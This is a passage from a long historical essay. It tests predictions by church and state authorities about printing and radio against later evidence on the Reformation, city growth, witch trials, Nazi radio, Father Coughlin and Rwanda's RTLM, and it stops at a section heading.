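Filippo de Strata, the Venetian monk, is much better known, but he spoke only for himself. Writers disagree about whether he was a Benedictine or a Dominican. His plea to the Doge, from 1473 or 1474, accompanied a manuscript of saints' lives that he had translated into Italian, and he hoped for a gift or reward in return. History of Information's *Scribe Filippo de Strata's Polemic Against Printing* gives the whole text in English. Besides the complaint about girls reading Ovid, he argued that cheap books let people who knew no Latin set themselves up as teachers. He called writing "a maiden with a pen, a harlot in print", and urged the Doge to "lay low the printing-presses".

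Engelsberg Ideas adds that de Strata feared what would happen when ignorant people read the Bible in crude Italian translations and interpreted it for themselves. Berthold of Mainz had much the same worry, but he appointed examiners to deal with it. De Strata is the only person in these documents who wanted the presses gone.

De Strata's complaint about faulty texts had more support. Perotti shared it, and the historian Giorgio Merula was unsure whether printing would help or harm classical scholarship. In 1481 the editor Gerolamo Squarzafico lamented the illiteracy of printers in a letter he passed off as the work of the dead scholar Francesco Filelfo. These men needed accurate texts for their work and had reason to notice bad ones, but none of them spoke for a university or any other institution.

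Johannes Trithemius, the Benedictine abbot of Sponheim in Germany, wrote *In Praise of Scribes* in 1492 after a fellow abbot asked him for something to keep his monks copying. Trithemius told the monks that words on parchment would last a thousand years, while a paper book might survive two hundred at most. History of Information's *Trithemius Favors Vellum over Paper for Long Term Information Storage* also quotes his argument that some books worth having would always remain unprinted, however many the presses produced. Trithemius thought that a monk who used printing as a reason to stop copying was hiding his own laziness.

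Trithemius had the treatise printed in Mainz in 1494. Benecchi (2024), in *Édition, traduction et commentaire du De laude scriptorum de Jean Trithème*, records a change that Trithemius seems to have made before it was printed. The 1492 manuscripts say that a printed book, being paper, soon falls apart when it gets wet. The printed edition says that it soon perishes completely, wet or not. Trithemius was a regular customer of its printer, Peter von Friedberg, who published 53 editions, 19 of them by Trithemius.

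Scholars disagree about whether the treatise is an attack on printing. Benecchi reports that the historians Ferdinand Geldner and Michael Giesecke read it as one, while others find that reading too simple because Trithemius later praised printing. Purple Motes' *Trithemius on printing, scribes, and reason* (2012) quotes a later passage in which he calls printing a "marvelous" art. Brann's *A Monastic Dilemma Posed by the Invention of Printing* (1979) counts him among the strongest advocates of printing in the Renaissance.

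The second reading fits the evidence better. Only one of the sixteen chapter titles mentions printing, and most of the book is about why copying is good for monks. Trithemius also increased his abbey's library from 48 books to about 2,000, partly with printed ones. His estimate of how long paper lasts can be checked regardless of his view of the press, but it was his own, not his order's.

### Six claims to check

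Leaving out objections from individuals, the judgments from churches, governments and the Genoese scribes contain six claims that a historian could check against what happened. The Würzburg foreword and the Genoese petition only imply their claims, through the requests they contain.

| Claim | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Printing will make books cheap and plentiful, and so increase learning | Venice's councillors in 1469 (on price and quantity); Berthold of Mainz in 1485 and Leo X in 1515 (on learning) |
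| Printing will take work away from scribes | Genoa's scribes and illuminators, 1472 |
| Printing will give the churches of a diocese correct and uniform service books | The Prince-Bishop of Würzburg and his chapter, 1479 |
| German translations will corrupt the meaning of Scripture and mislead lay readers | Berthold of Mainz, 1485 |
| Printing will spread views contrary to the Catholic faith, and the scandals will grow | Alexander VI, 1501 (on the spread of such views); Leo X, 1515 |
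| Printing will help the Church to convert unbelievers, by producing Catholics who know their languages | Leo X, 1515 |

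## What did printing lead to, and had anyone in authority foreseen it?

Printing did spread what the popes called heresy, and it made books cheap, as Venice's councillors had expected. But no official is known to have predicted that cities with presses would outgrow similar cities without them, or that a printed manual would help spread witch trials.

### Heresy

Preachers had spread heresy long before the printing press. Jan Hus won a large following in Bohemia with views close to Luther's, including an attack on the sale of indulgences, and the Church burned him in 1415. According to the research review *Causes and consequences of the Protestant Reformation* (Becker, Pfaff and Rubin, 2016), the pope and the emperor then used force to stop his movement from spreading further. Luther's ideas spread faster than Hus's had. Between 1517 and 1520 he wrote 30 publications, which sold more than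 300,000 copies. *The Role of Printing in Medieval and Reformation Europe*, from University of Arizona Libraries, cites an estimate that Wittenberg's printers produced about three million copies of all kinds between 1517 and 1546.

Protestants clearly used the press, but they might have won the same towns by preaching. To test whether printing mattered, Rubin recorded which European cities had a press by 1500 and which were Protestant in 1530, 1560 and 1600. In a simple comparison, cities with presses were less likely to turn Protestant, because printers had favoured large cities and bishops' seats, which were slower to accept the Reformation. After allowing for size, bishops, universities, trade and distance to the reformers' bases in Wittenberg and Zurich, Rubin found that cities with presses were 11 percentage points more likely to be Protestant in 1600. There was no clear difference in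 1530, when Luther's pamphlets should have mattered most.

Rubin suspected that his estimates were still too low because the Church had been enthusiastic about printing early on, so he used distance from Mainz as an instrumental variable. The estimates rose to 52 percentage points for 1530, 44 for 1560 and 29 for 1600. In the version published in 2014, Rubin describes the 1600 figure as a minimum. An effect of that size means that if 30 in every 100 cities without a press had turned Protestant by 1600, about 59 in every 100 similar cities with one would have.

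These numbers depend heavily on the method. The effect for 1600 is nearly three times as large with the instrument as without it, and under one alternative statistical model it is slightly negative and can't be distinguished from zero. Distance from Mainz could also reflect something else about central Germany that favoured Luther. Rubin found that it did not predict which cities governed themselves, had a bishop or belonged to the Hanseatic League, a network of trading cities, but he could test only factors he could measure. He also used each city's official religion as the outcome, and after a settlement in 1555 the ruler of a German territory generally chose its religion, so the figures for 1600 partly reflect princes' decisions.

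Boerner, Rubin and Severgnini (2021), in *A Time to Print, a Time to Reform*, put the effect at 33 points in 1530 and 36 in 1600. They used Rubin's data on presses and the same instrument, so this is not an independent check. The estimates also cast doubt on his finding that the effect faded over the century.

The content of printed books provides better evidence. Dittmar and Seabold (2019), in *New media and competition*, studied this content and the number of competing firms in each city. An earlier draft, *New Media and Market Structure* (2017), describes how they sorted religious works into Protestant and Catholic. They used a computer to identify which title words were associated with each side among 459 authors whose faith was known, then classified the remaining authors by those words. The method was correct for about 86 per cent of the known authors. Protestant works spread most in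 cities where several printers were competing when Luther's theses appeared, and cities with more Protestant printing in those first years were more likely to pass laws establishing the Reformation.

Competition among printers made it easier to publish Protestant works, because city councils at first opposed the reformers and were also good customers of printers. Nearly 40 per cent of printing cities had only one firm, which could lose its official work by publishing Luther. In cities with several firms, one usually had the council's business and the others were freer to print what sold. All five of Strasbourg's major firms produced Protestant works, including one run by a committed Catholic. In Erfurt, Johann Knappe published both Luther and the papal bull condemning him.

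Open-minded cities may have attracted both more printers and more Protestants. To address this, Dittmar and Seabold looked at the deaths of master printers. A death tended to break up agreements between firms and let newcomers in, and its timing was unrelated to the townspeople's religious views. Deaths shortly before 1517 led to more competition, and the links between competition and both Protestant printing and Reformation laws remained. Since this test doesn't use distance from Mainz, it supports Rubin's conclusion without sharing his main weakness.

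Printing was only one cause of the Reformation's spread. Becker and colleagues also point to students who took Luther's ideas home from university, princes who followed their neighbours, and Ottoman attacks that kept Catholic armies busy elsewhere. But there is good evidence that printing played a real part. By the Church's own definition of heresy, the warnings of Alexander VI and Leo X proved correct. The outcome was worse for the Church than the greater scandals Leo had feared, as 50 of the Holy Roman Empire's 65 imperial cities accepted the Reformation, at least for a time.

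### Cheap books, learning and the scribes

As predicted, books became cheap and plentiful within fifty years. Dittmar reports that the real price of books fell by two-thirds between 1450 and 1500. By then, printers had produced nearly eight million books, perhaps more than Europe's scribes had copied in the previous thousand years.

Learning took longer to spread. Thomas Platter, born in Switzerland in 1499, remembered a school where nine teachers lectured at once in one room and nobody had a printed book. He began his formal schooling at 18, worked as a rope maker to pay for books, taught himself Greek and Hebrew, and became a wealthy schoolmaster and printer. Platter is only one case, but in later work on universities, Dittmar finds that professors' pay rose relative to skilled wages after printing arrived, most of all in the sciences. The rise began before the Reformation. Literacy rose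 over the following centuries.

Some of that increase came through Protestantism, because Luther wanted everyone to read the Bible. Becker and colleagues describe research on Prussia in 1871, where literacy was 8 percentage points higher in wholly Protestant counties than in wholly Catholic ones. Berthold of Mainz and Leo X were right that printing would increase learning, though they would have hated the movement that brought about part of the increase.

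Genoa's scribes also had good reason to worry. In the 1480s a good scribe could charge one florin to copy 20 pages. Dittmar and Seabold give the accounts of a press that paid three florins to typeset 20 pages of Plato and then printed almost 1,000 copies. Paper and presswork cost extra, but the typesetting cost only as much as three handwritten copies. Scribes remained in business for more than a century, and these figures don't show how many lost their livelihoods. But the Genoese had predicted only that they would lose certain products, such as breviaries and grammars, and their claim is borne out, though indirectly, by the fact that bishops and schools went on to buy these from printers.

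The Prince-Bishop of Würzburg hoped printing would make service books correct and uniform, and the evidence supports only part of that hope. The matching missals at Regensburg show that copies within an edition were uniform, but they don't show that the text was correct or that every parish bought one.

Berthold said that German translations would corrupt the meaning of Scripture and mislead ordinary readers. Neither claim can be tested. Luther's German Bible went through many editions, but Catholics and Protestants disagreed about what Scripture meant, so they could not agree on whether a translation had corrupted it. Berthold may also have worried about the wrong readers. According to Dittmar and Seabold, Protestant print usually reached clergy and educated laypeople first, and they then spread its ideas by word of mouth.

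Leo also claimed that printing would help the Church convert unbelievers by teaching Catholics their languages. Catholic missionaries did make many converts in the following century, but often under colonial rule. Testing his claim would require comparing missions with printed language books to similar missions without them.

### The growth of cities

Dittmar used population as a sign of prosperity because nobody recorded incomes city by city in the sixteenth century. More people died in early modern cities than were born there, so a city grew only if it attracted migrants. He compared cities that had a press by 1500 with others of similar size, location and institutions, and found that the printing cities grew 60 per cent faster between 1500 and 1600. For example, if a city without a press grew by a third, a similar one with a press would have grown by a little more than half.

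The printing cities had grown no faster than the others in the century before, which makes it less likely that printers simply chose cities that were about to boom. Dittmar's estimate of their growth advantage rises from about 20 percentage points to 78 when he uses distance from Mainz as an instrument for printing. The same calculation with distance from Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice or Wittenberg gave no significant result. Printing fairly clearly helped these cities to grow, but it is much less clear by how much.

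Most of the gain went to ports. Inland cities with presses had only a small advantage, which could have been due to chance. Dittmar attributes this to the manuals printers sold, which taught merchants to calculate interest and exchange rates and to keep accounts, skills that were most valuable in long-distance trade. The first known printed mathematics book, published at Treviso in 1478, was for young men going into business. Dittmar and Seabold support this explanation. They find that cities grew where printers produced merchants' manuals, but find no reliable link between growth and other kinds of printing. The result for ports is less certain than the overall one because it is based on only 16 ports with presses and 29 without.

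Economists who looked at whole countries had missed these gains. Books were such a small part of the economy that even a steep fall in their price barely affected national productivity. The larger benefits came through merchants' skills, and these benefits stayed close to the presses because books were heavy and easily damaged. Sending 21 books from Lyon to Medina del Campo in Spain cost as much as a skilled craftsman earned in 30 days. National figures also average the cities that gained with the many places that did not.

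City figures, by contrast, can overstate the effect of printing. If migrants went to a printing city instead of a neighbouring town, the comparison would show a large gain even though the country as a whole had gained nothing. Dittmar estimates that printing accounted for 18 to 68 per cent of all city growth in the century, but this assumes that presses did not reduce growth in other towns.

The advantage also shrank over time. Before any adjustment for other differences, printing cities grew 20 points more than the rest between 1500 and 1600, but only 7 points more between 1500 and 1800. In Germany they ended up behind the other cities, partly because the Thirty Years War of 1618–1648 emptied many flourishing cities. Dittmar links the war to printing, because it was a religious conflict and printing had helped to divide the two sides.

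### Witch trials

Harari's example of the witch hunts has a little statistical support. European courts prosecuted about 90,000 people for witchcraft between 1450 and 1750 and executed about half of them. Belief in witches was very old, but in the fifteenth century some theologians developed a new theory that witches had made pacts with the devil and were conspiring against Christian society. In 1487 Heinrich Kramer, a Dominican inquisitor, published the *Malleus maleficarum*, or *Hammer of Witches*. It combined this theory with instructions for investigating and convicting suspects, and urged town magistrates to use them. Printers in nine cities eventually produced 28 editions.

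Sociologists have compared the dates of these editions with the dates of the first witch trials in 553 cities in and around the Holy Roman Empire between 1400 and 1650. About a quarter of the cities held at least one trial. For each year, the researchers counted the editions published in the previous ten years. When that count rose from its average of about 1.1 to about 2.8, the odds that a city would hold its first trial rose by 30 per cent, after allowing for religious battles, weather and forms of government. A 1 in 1,000 chance in a given year, for example, would become about 1.3 in 1,000.

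The count of the manual's editions is the same for every city in a given year, so its link with trials could reflect something else that changed at the same time. Distance from the manual's printers made no difference to when a city started trials, though one might expect nearby cities to have started sooner if the manual encouraged them. That isn't decisive, because books travel and nobody knows where most of the copies went. Trials in neighbouring cities and trade links with other well-connected cities were clearer influences. The manual probably helped to spread the trials, but much of the spread seems to have come from magistrates copying one another.

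The Church had been looking for books that contradicted its teaching, but it supported this one. The manual included a papal bull in which Innocent VIII, who also issued the first papal bull about printing, called for the suppression of witchcraft. It also carried an approval in the name of Cologne's theologians, whose university already had the power to police the book trade. An examiner who applied Leo's rule of 1515 conscientiously would have had no reason to reject it.

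### What licensing achieved

Leo's licensing rule had covered the whole Church for more than two years when Luther's theses appeared, yet printers in several German cities published them within months. Rubin lists Magdeburg among these cities, although Alexander VI's licensing order had applied there since 1501. Dittmar and Seabold quote a historian who describes the early trade as "free to develop without regulation by governments, princely houses or the Church". That overlooks the decrees, but it seems fair given how little effect they had.

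The popes needed local rulers to enforce the rule, and Germany was divided among princes and self-governing cities. Frederick the Wise of Saxony refused to send Luther to Rome, though he seems to have remained a Catholic. Stopping one printer also did little good. Books were expensive to move, so printers usually reprinted a popular work in their own city instead of importing copies, and a text suppressed in one place could continue to appear in another.

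Official contracts seem to have restrained printers more than licences did. The printers known to have worked for city councils were not early supporters of the Reformation, probably because they did not want to lose the business. Some cities restricted religious printing later, but only in reaction to the spread of Protestant ideas.

Catholic rulers who used force had mixed success. In the Low Countries, the Spanish Habsburgs burned nearly 2,000 Protestants between 1523 and 1555. What is now Belgium remained Catholic, but the northern provinces broke away and became Protestant. In Italy, 56 cities had presses by 1500, compared with 40 in Germany, and none of the Italian cities turned Protestant. Censorship and the papacy's political power may both have helped to keep Italy Catholic, but without a Protestant Italian city for comparison, nobody can separate their effects. Italy shows that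 a press alone was not enough to turn a city Protestant, but that doesn't refute Alexander's warning, which was about printers in the German provinces.

### How soon, and by whose values?

Any judgment of printing's effects would have depended on when it was made. After fifty years of printing, an observer would have seen cheap books but very few of the later effects. Someone checking Alexander's warning in 1510 could reasonably have called it a false alarm, but by 1530 about a third of German-speaking cities had turned Protestant. The growth of printing cities became clear only over the sixteenth century, and the effect on literacy took longer still. Some of the largest witch hunts, at Würzburg and Bamberg, took place between 1625 and 1632, about 140 years after Kramer's manual first appeared. Pettegree notes in *Print and the Reformation* that even Luther's praise of the press came in retrospect.

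Whether a correct prediction was also a warning worth heeding depends on the values of the person judging it. A modern reader who values religious freedom may be glad that Leo's remedy failed but still has to credit him with the prediction. On witchcraft, the disagreement is between people of Leo's time and people today. Catholics and Protestants both used Kramer's manual, and a magistrate of 1600 on either side might have counted its wide circulation among the benefits of printing.

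## How was radio judged, and what did it do?

Governments took charge of radio much sooner than the popes had taken charge of printing. Within ten years of the first regular broadcasts, Britain, Germany and the United States all had rules about who could broadcast and for what purpose. Some control was unavoidable, because stations on the same wavelength drown each other out. But officials also worried about what broadcasters might do to their listeners, especially in politics. Economists have since measured radio's political effects in several countries, and their results show that the worry was justified. In Germany, though, the controls that officials set up to prevent abuse later helped the Nazis.

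### The pope's station and the pope's warning

In February 1929, four days after Vatican City became a state, Pope Pius XI commissioned the radio pioneer Guglielmo Marconi to build a station there, according to Vatican News' *February 12, 1931, the day Vatican Radio was born* (2019). That December, in *Divini illius magistri* (1929), a letter to the Church about education, he named radio, cinema and cheap immoral books as dangers to inexperienced young people. He thought these media could be "of great utility for instruction and education" if sound principles guided them, but said people too often used them as "an incentive to evil passions and greed for gain".

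That was conditional acceptance, like Leo X's bull on printing, but Pius proposed no licensing. He asked parents and teachers to be watchful and praised the associations that advised them. He also wrote that young people should remain in the society around them, forewarned about its temptations.

Vatican Radio opened on 12 February 1931 with a speech in Latin by Pope Pius XI. Time's *Station HVJ* reported that American networks relayed it through about 150 stations in the United States and Canada, while the Soviet government forbade its stations to relay it. In the speech (*Il primo radiomessaggio di Papa Pio XI a tutte le genti*, 1931), Pius recalled the command to preach to all nations and thanked God for letting human words reach the ends of the earth. He addressed missionaries, rulers, workers, employers and the sick, and prayed that people outside the Church would join it. The speech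 implies that radio would help the Church preach to every people and win some of them over.

### Why governments wanted control

The first British broadcaster, the British Broadcasting Company, was a private firm. In 1923 a government committee under Sir Frederick Sykes advised against large-scale advertising on the air. According to the extracts from official reports in Terra Media's *Quotes Official*, the committee expected advertisements to lower the standard of programmes and favour the few firms that could afford scarce airtime. It also thought that a large number of advertisements would make broadcasting unpopular and so "defeat its own ends".

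In 1926 a second committee, under the Earl of Crawford, proposed that a public corporation should run broadcasting as "Trustee for the national interest" (quoted in Terra Media's *Official British media reports*). According to Hansard, the official record of Parliament, the government's spokesman in the House of Commons paid tribute to the private company but said that a system suited to radio's infancy would not meet the needs of its maturity.

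The new BBC was less independent than the word "trustee" suggests. In a 1936 debate (Hansard, 1936), an MP described British broadcasting as "in the last resort under absolute Government control". The BBC had to transmit anything a government department sent it, and the Postmaster-General could forbid any broadcast. The Leader of the Opposition had complained that the government put out a series of broadcasts around the 1931 election and allowed no reply.

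The United States left its radio stations in private hands but required licences. The Federal Radio Commission, which issued the licences, wrote in its annual report for 1929 that stations existed "to serve the public" and not to further anyone's "private or selfish interests". It held that a station that broadcast only for a small part of its audience was discriminating against the rest. The commission was setting a standard for broadcasters, so its statement contains no prediction to score.

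In 1924 Germany's minister of home affairs, Karl Jarres, argued that radio should be regulated because someone could otherwise use it to gain an abusive political influence over the masses. This was a prediction, since Germany had only 16,000 radio subscribers that May, though it had more than 460,000 by December.

The German state then took a majority stake in Dradag, the agency that produced political news for all the regional stations, and required its editors to follow the government's official positions. In 1926 the authorities banned all political content. For about three years German stations broadcast concerts, plays, lectures, sport and the weather, and they carried no campaigning in the 1928 election.

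### The convention of 1936

By the mid-1930s governments were also worried about broadcasts from abroad. On 23 September 1936, delegates in Geneva agreed to the League of Nations' convention on *The Use of Broadcasting in the Cause of Peace* (1936). The convention aimed to prevent inflammatory broadcasts during international crises, according to *Influence of Radio* (1936), a report in New Zealand's Poverty Bay Herald.

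Most of the states that most needed restraining stayed out of the League's 1936 broadcasting convention. Germany had left the League in 1933 and was not a party. Italy took a prominent part in the talks and then withdrew, Hungary withheld its signature, and the Soviet Union signed with reservations, according to the Evening Star's *In Cause of Peace* (1936). Lord Cranborne, who signed for Britain, called the convention a first step. In *The Political Use of the Radio*, Grandin (1939) wrote that broadcasting often served "to incite hatred throughout the world".

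Governments had been using radio for propaganda for years before the convention, so it was hardly a forecast that they would. But it did rest on the claim that hostile broadcasts could turn ordinary listeners against other nations, which was still unproven in 1936.

### German radio and the Nazi vote

Jarres's fear about political influence is the easiest of these claims to test, because the political slant of German broadcasts changed while the transmitters stayed in the same places. In 1929 the Nazis and other right-wing parties organised a referendum against Germany's First World War reparations. The government campaigned against it on the radio and afterwards kept broadcasting political news and speeches that favoured its own side. In the 1930 election it gave airtime to all the main parties except the Nazis and the Communists. In the 1932 presidential election, only the incumbent, Paul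 von Hindenburg, could speak on the air.

Hindenburg appointed Hitler chancellor on 30 January 1933, with an election due on 5 March. Hitler had never spoken on the radio before, but he did so 16 times in the next five weeks.

Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, estimated how these broadcasts affected the vote. They calculated signal strength in more than 900 districts from the position and power of each transmitter. They then used radio subscription records to estimate how many households in each district would have had a radio, given that signal, and compared changes in the Nazi vote between districts with better and worse reception.

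In September 1930, each additional percentage point of households predicted to have a radio reduced the Nazis' gain since the previous election by 0.217 of a point. In the average district the predicted share of households was 18.76 per cent, so the total effect of radio was:

0.217 × 18.76 ≈ 4.1 percentage points

Without radio, then, the Nazis would have won about 22.3 per cent of the vote instead of 18.2. In March 1933 radio helped them instead. The predicted share of households with radio was by then 22.83 per cent, and each point of that share added 0.128 of a point to the Nazi vote, or 2.9 points in all. Without radio they would have won about 41.0 per cent instead of 43.9. Those 2.9 points were about a quarter of the party's gain since November.

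The state put transmitters near large cities, where people voted differently anyway, so the link between reception and votes might not be due to radio. Adena and colleagues controlled for population, distance from the nearest large city, religion, occupations and voting in 1924, but they could have missed something. Two of their checks are more convincing than these controls. In 1928, when there was no politics on the radio, good reception made no difference to the Nazi vote. They also fixed the map of signal strength at a single date, so that only the content of the broadcasts varied, and the effect still changed direction between 1930 and 1933. If some unmeasured feature of the districts with good reception had made them resist the Nazis, its effect would have had to reverse at the same time as the broadcasts did.

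Radio had a modest effect on the Nazis' rise. Their share of the vote rose from 2.6 per cent in 1928 to 18.3 per cent in 1930 despite hostile radio coverage. Hitler became chancellor through negotiations among conservative politicians, before he had made a broadcast. Joseph Goebbels, his propaganda minister, said in August 1933 that the Nazis could not have taken power, or used it as they had, without radio. He had good reason to exaggerate, and the figures don't support his claim about taking power.

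The republic's broadcasts seem to have been more persuasive than the Nazis' first campaign. Adena and colleagues calculated persuasion rates, meaning the share of an audience that changes its behaviour because of what it hears. Assuming that four voters listened to each registered radio, they put the rate at 36.8 per cent for the government's message in 1930 and 9.8 per cent for the Nazis' in 1933. The Nazi campaign was shorter, and it was aimed mainly at poor workers, who seldom owned a radio. It is also harder to persuade people to vote for a party than to persuade them not to, since people can avoid voting for it by staying at home.

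Radio may have done more for the party's recruitment. By the same method, Adena and colleagues attribute 58 per cent of new Nazi members between February and May 1933 to the broadcasts. This is a rough estimate that compares Germany with a hypothetical Germany that had no radio, and it comes from the 613 districts with usable membership records.

### How a safeguard became a weapon

Jarres wanted the state to control radio so that nobody could abuse it, and for a few years this roughly worked. In 1929 later ministers used the control they had inherited to defend the republic against its enemies. In the second half of 1932 the government of Franz von Papen put the regional stations under the Ministry of the Interior. His interior minister ordered all of them to carry a daily "Government Hour", in which ministers could give supposedly unpolitical talks in support of their policies.

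Hitler therefore didn't have to win over nine regional companies or buy airtime when he took office. Nazi officials had appeared on the radio four times in the ten years before his appointment, and 28 times in the five weeks after. They shut out every other party except their coalition partner, which got 12 appearances. They had not yet replaced the staff and did not have complete control until the autumn, but they already had enough control for an election campaign.

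Adena and colleagues conclude that restrictions on extremist speech help the media to protect a young democracy, but their evidence is narrower. The Nazis were off the air for both the 1928 and 1930 elections. Radio carried no politics in 1928, and by 1930 the government had added its own news and speeches, so the 4.1 points measure the effect of that material, not the effect of excluding the Nazis.

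Centralisation alone also does not explain what followed. By the summer of 1933 the Nazis had closed all the independent newspapers, even though these had not been under a single ministry, and they would probably have taken over separate regional radio stations too. But that would have taken time, and the election was only five weeks away when Hitler became chancellor.

### Broadcasts against the Jews

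Antisemitic broadcasts were fairly rare in 1933 and 1934, became prominent in September 1935 when the regime announced new laws against Jews, and were constant from the start of 1939. Elections no longer meant anything, so Adena and colleagues looked at other signs of listeners' behaviour, including how many antisemitic letters people in each city sent to the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer*. They also looked at how many Jews were deported before 1942, when deportation still depended largely on denunciations by neighbours.

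Cities where the radio signal was one standard deviation stronger (a typical difference between cities) had 21 per cent more deportations, compared with an average of 11.7 people per city, and 22 per cent more letters. Reception had no clear effect on attacks on synagogues in November 1938, perhaps because party officials organised most of that violence.

These effects are averages, and they varied widely between cities. During the Black Death of 1348–50, people in some German cities murdered their Jewish neighbours, whom they blamed for the plague, while other cities with Jewish communities had no pogroms. Earlier researchers had found that twentieth-century antisemitism tended to be stronger in the cities where medieval pogroms took place. In those cities, the effect of Nazi radio was about three times the average. In cities that had a medieval Jewish community but no pogrom, better reception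 was associated with 28 per cent fewer deportations and 45 per cent fewer letters.

Adena and colleagues suggest that listeners who knew the broadcasts were false drew conclusions about the regime and became less willing to help it or more willing to hide people. Nobody can observe that reasoning directly, and an event six centuries old is a crude measure of people's opinions. But the researchers found a similar pattern with two other measures, the 1924 vote for an extreme nationalist party and inequality in landholding. With both, the broadcasts had the most effect where people were already inclined to accept them, though there was much less sign of a backlash elsewhere.

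### Father Coughlin

American radio had the opposite arrangement, with private stations that sold airtime, and a demagogue used it too. Charles Coughlin, a Catholic priest, began broadcasting children's programmes in the 1920s. During the Depression he turned to politics and bought time on a national network of stations. Wang (2021), in *Media, Pulpit, and Populist Persuasion*, puts his audience at 30 million a week. By 1936 he was campaigning against President Roosevelt, and in the late 1930s he attacked Jews and defended Nazism as a protection against communism.

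Wang's method resembles the German one. He calculated how strongly Coughlin's stations reached each county and compared similar counties that happened to get stronger or weaker signals. Roosevelt won the 1936 election by a landslide, but a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure to Coughlin cut his share of the vote by about two percentage points, according to ScienceNews' *Tianyi Wang*. In the American Economic Association's interview *Demagoguery on the airwaves* (2021), Wang said this meant that Coughlin had persuaded about 28 per cent of his listeners to vote against the president. The rate in most studies of news media is between 6 and 20 per cent.

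As in Germany, a change in the broadcasts helps to show that radio was the cause. Cities that heard more of Coughlin were more likely to form a branch of the German-American Bund, a pro-Nazi organisation, but only after he became more openly antisemitic. A further test in Wang (2020), an earlier version of the paper, uses his change of attitude towards Roosevelt between 1932 and 1936 and confirms the effect on the vote.

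The Federal Radio Commission's rule against using stations for private interests evidently did not stop Father Coughlin. The National Association of Broadcasters, the industry's own trade group, decided in 1939 to take him off the air. In May 1942 his archbishop, Edward Mooney, ordered him to give up everything except parish work, as Mirror News' *A Look Back at the History of Father Coughlin* recounts. Wang found that the effects of his broadcasts lasted after they ended.

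Neither system was safe. State control gave the Nazis all of German radio at once, and an open market let Coughlin build a national audience without winning an election or persuading any editor to publish him. Unlike the Nazis' rivals, however, Coughlin's could reply.

### Rwanda in 1994

The most extreme claim about radio is that it can lead people to kill. In 1993 Hutu hardliners in Rwanda founded RTLM, a station that mixed pop music and gossip with abuse of the Tutsi minority. During the genocide of 1994 its presenters called for the killing of Tutsi civilians and sometimes told the killers where to find them.

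In *Propaganda and Conflict*, Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) compared places in Rwanda where hills blocked radio signals with places where they did not. He measured participation in the violence by the number of people prosecuted in each of about 1,000 local courts, roughly 509,000 in all. Participation was higher where reception was better, and he attributes about 51,000 perpetrators, a tenth of the total, to the station. He also estimated that spillovers between neighbouring villages caused more of the violence by organised militias than the direct effect of reception did.

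In *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, Danning (2018) objects that reception is a poor guide to listening. In the median locality the signal covered only a tenth of the land, but Rwandans often gathered to listen where reception was good, and many worked on high slopes. One militia member used to sit on the roof of his shop with a radio to his ear, then climb down to tell a crowd what he had heard. Danning also found that leaving the radio variable out of the statistical model made almost no difference to its predictions.

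The first objection is less damaging than it looks. If reception is only a rough guide to listening, the error will usually hide a real effect instead of creating a false one. It would create one only if places with good reception were more violent for some other reason. The second objection is more serious, though something that caused a tenth of the violence might not improve the predictions by much anyway. Danning accepts that his test doesn't prove the broadcasts had no effect. In *Research casts more doubt on the assumption that ‘hate speech’ causes violence*, his summary of the test for FIRE, the free-speech organisation where he worked, he agrees that some broadcasts helped people who were already killing, but he doubts that they turned ordinary listeners into killers.

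Good Authority's *Rhetoric and violence in the Rwandan genocide II* discusses a related argument by the scholar Scott Straus, that the broadcasts mattered only within a wider setting of violence. Rwanda was in a civil war, and the state was organising the massacres. Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate of 10 per cent is compatible with this argument, since it applies to a country where those conditions already existed. The estimate is plausible but uncertain, and most other researchers have had trouble finding a clear effect.

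### Was the political alarm justified?

The evidence supports Jarres's claim even without Rwanda. Radio gave politicians in Germany and the United States a new influence over the public, and some of them abused it. The influence was smaller than Goebbels boasted, at a few percentage points in an election, and it was strongest on people who already partly agreed. Jarres was wrong to expect the danger to come from radio that nobody controlled, because the worst abuse came from a government that controlled all of its country's radio.

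The evidence partly supports the claim behind the League's convention. The best of it comes from a later war, in the former Yugoslavia. Danning cites research by the economist Stefano DellaVigna and colleagues, who found that Croatian villages with better reception of Serbian radio gave more support to extreme nationalist parties. That research covers only one border region, decades after the convention. No one can test whether hostile broadcasts helped cause the war of 1939, because the governments behind them were also rearming and making territorial demands.

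### Children and radio thrillers

In 1936 about nine in ten New York households had a radio, and children in those homes listened for one to three hours a day. Many of the children liked crime dramas, and adults worried about the children's nerves. Orben (2020) argues in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* that such worries return with each new medium. She quotes, among others, Sidonie Gruenberg, director of the Child Study Association of America, who wrote in 1935 that "no locks will keep this intruder out".

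Gruenberg is a poor example of an alarmist, because in the same piece she pointed out that the cinema, the car, the telephone and the cheap paperback had all frightened parents in much the same way. Her colleague Josette Frank (1949) expected families to learn to use the newer media "as we have learned to use books".

The best-known warning came just outside the early window, in 1941, when a doctor, Mary Preston, published a study in *The Journal of Pediatrics* of several hundred children aged 6 to 16. She concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime and horror on the radio and in films, and compared their habit to a chronic alcoholic's drinking. The children who heard and watched the most of it were more nervous and fearful, ate and slept worse, and had poorer general health.

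Preston's comparison can't show that the dramas made the children ill. Anxious or sickly children may have spent more time indoors by the radio, and parents who let a child listen to murder dramas at bedtime may also have been careless about meals and sleep. She counted films and radio together, so we can't tell how much of the difference was due to each. A habit shared by more than half of all children is also hard to distinguish from ordinary enthusiasm.

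John DeBoer, a doctoral student at the University of Chicago, took more direct measurements. According to Time's *Measured Thrills*, he questioned 738 schoolchildren, had 486 watched while they listened, and used a modified lie detector to record the breathing, pulse and blood pressure of 148. He found that children often had violent physical reactions to radio drama. This supports the idea that the programmes excited them, but doesn't show that the programmes made them ill. Later research on lasting fright and poor sleep, some of which *Fear and the Media* describes, is mostly about television and films.

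The evidence bears out the claim that radio thrillers agitated children, but it can't be used to test the claims of addiction and lasting damage. Orben notes that worry about radio has practically disappeared and that many parents would now be delighted to find their children listening to a play. This change in parents' standards is not evidence about whether Preston's patients slept badly. Gruenberg, Preston and DeBoer all wrote as individuals, so their verdicts don't count as institutional judgments.

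Pius XI did speak for an institution, but his warning of "moral and religious shipwreck" among the young is also untestable. A Catholic could call the fall in churchgoing later in the century a shipwreck, while someone else could attribute it to causes other than radio.

### Advertising and preaching

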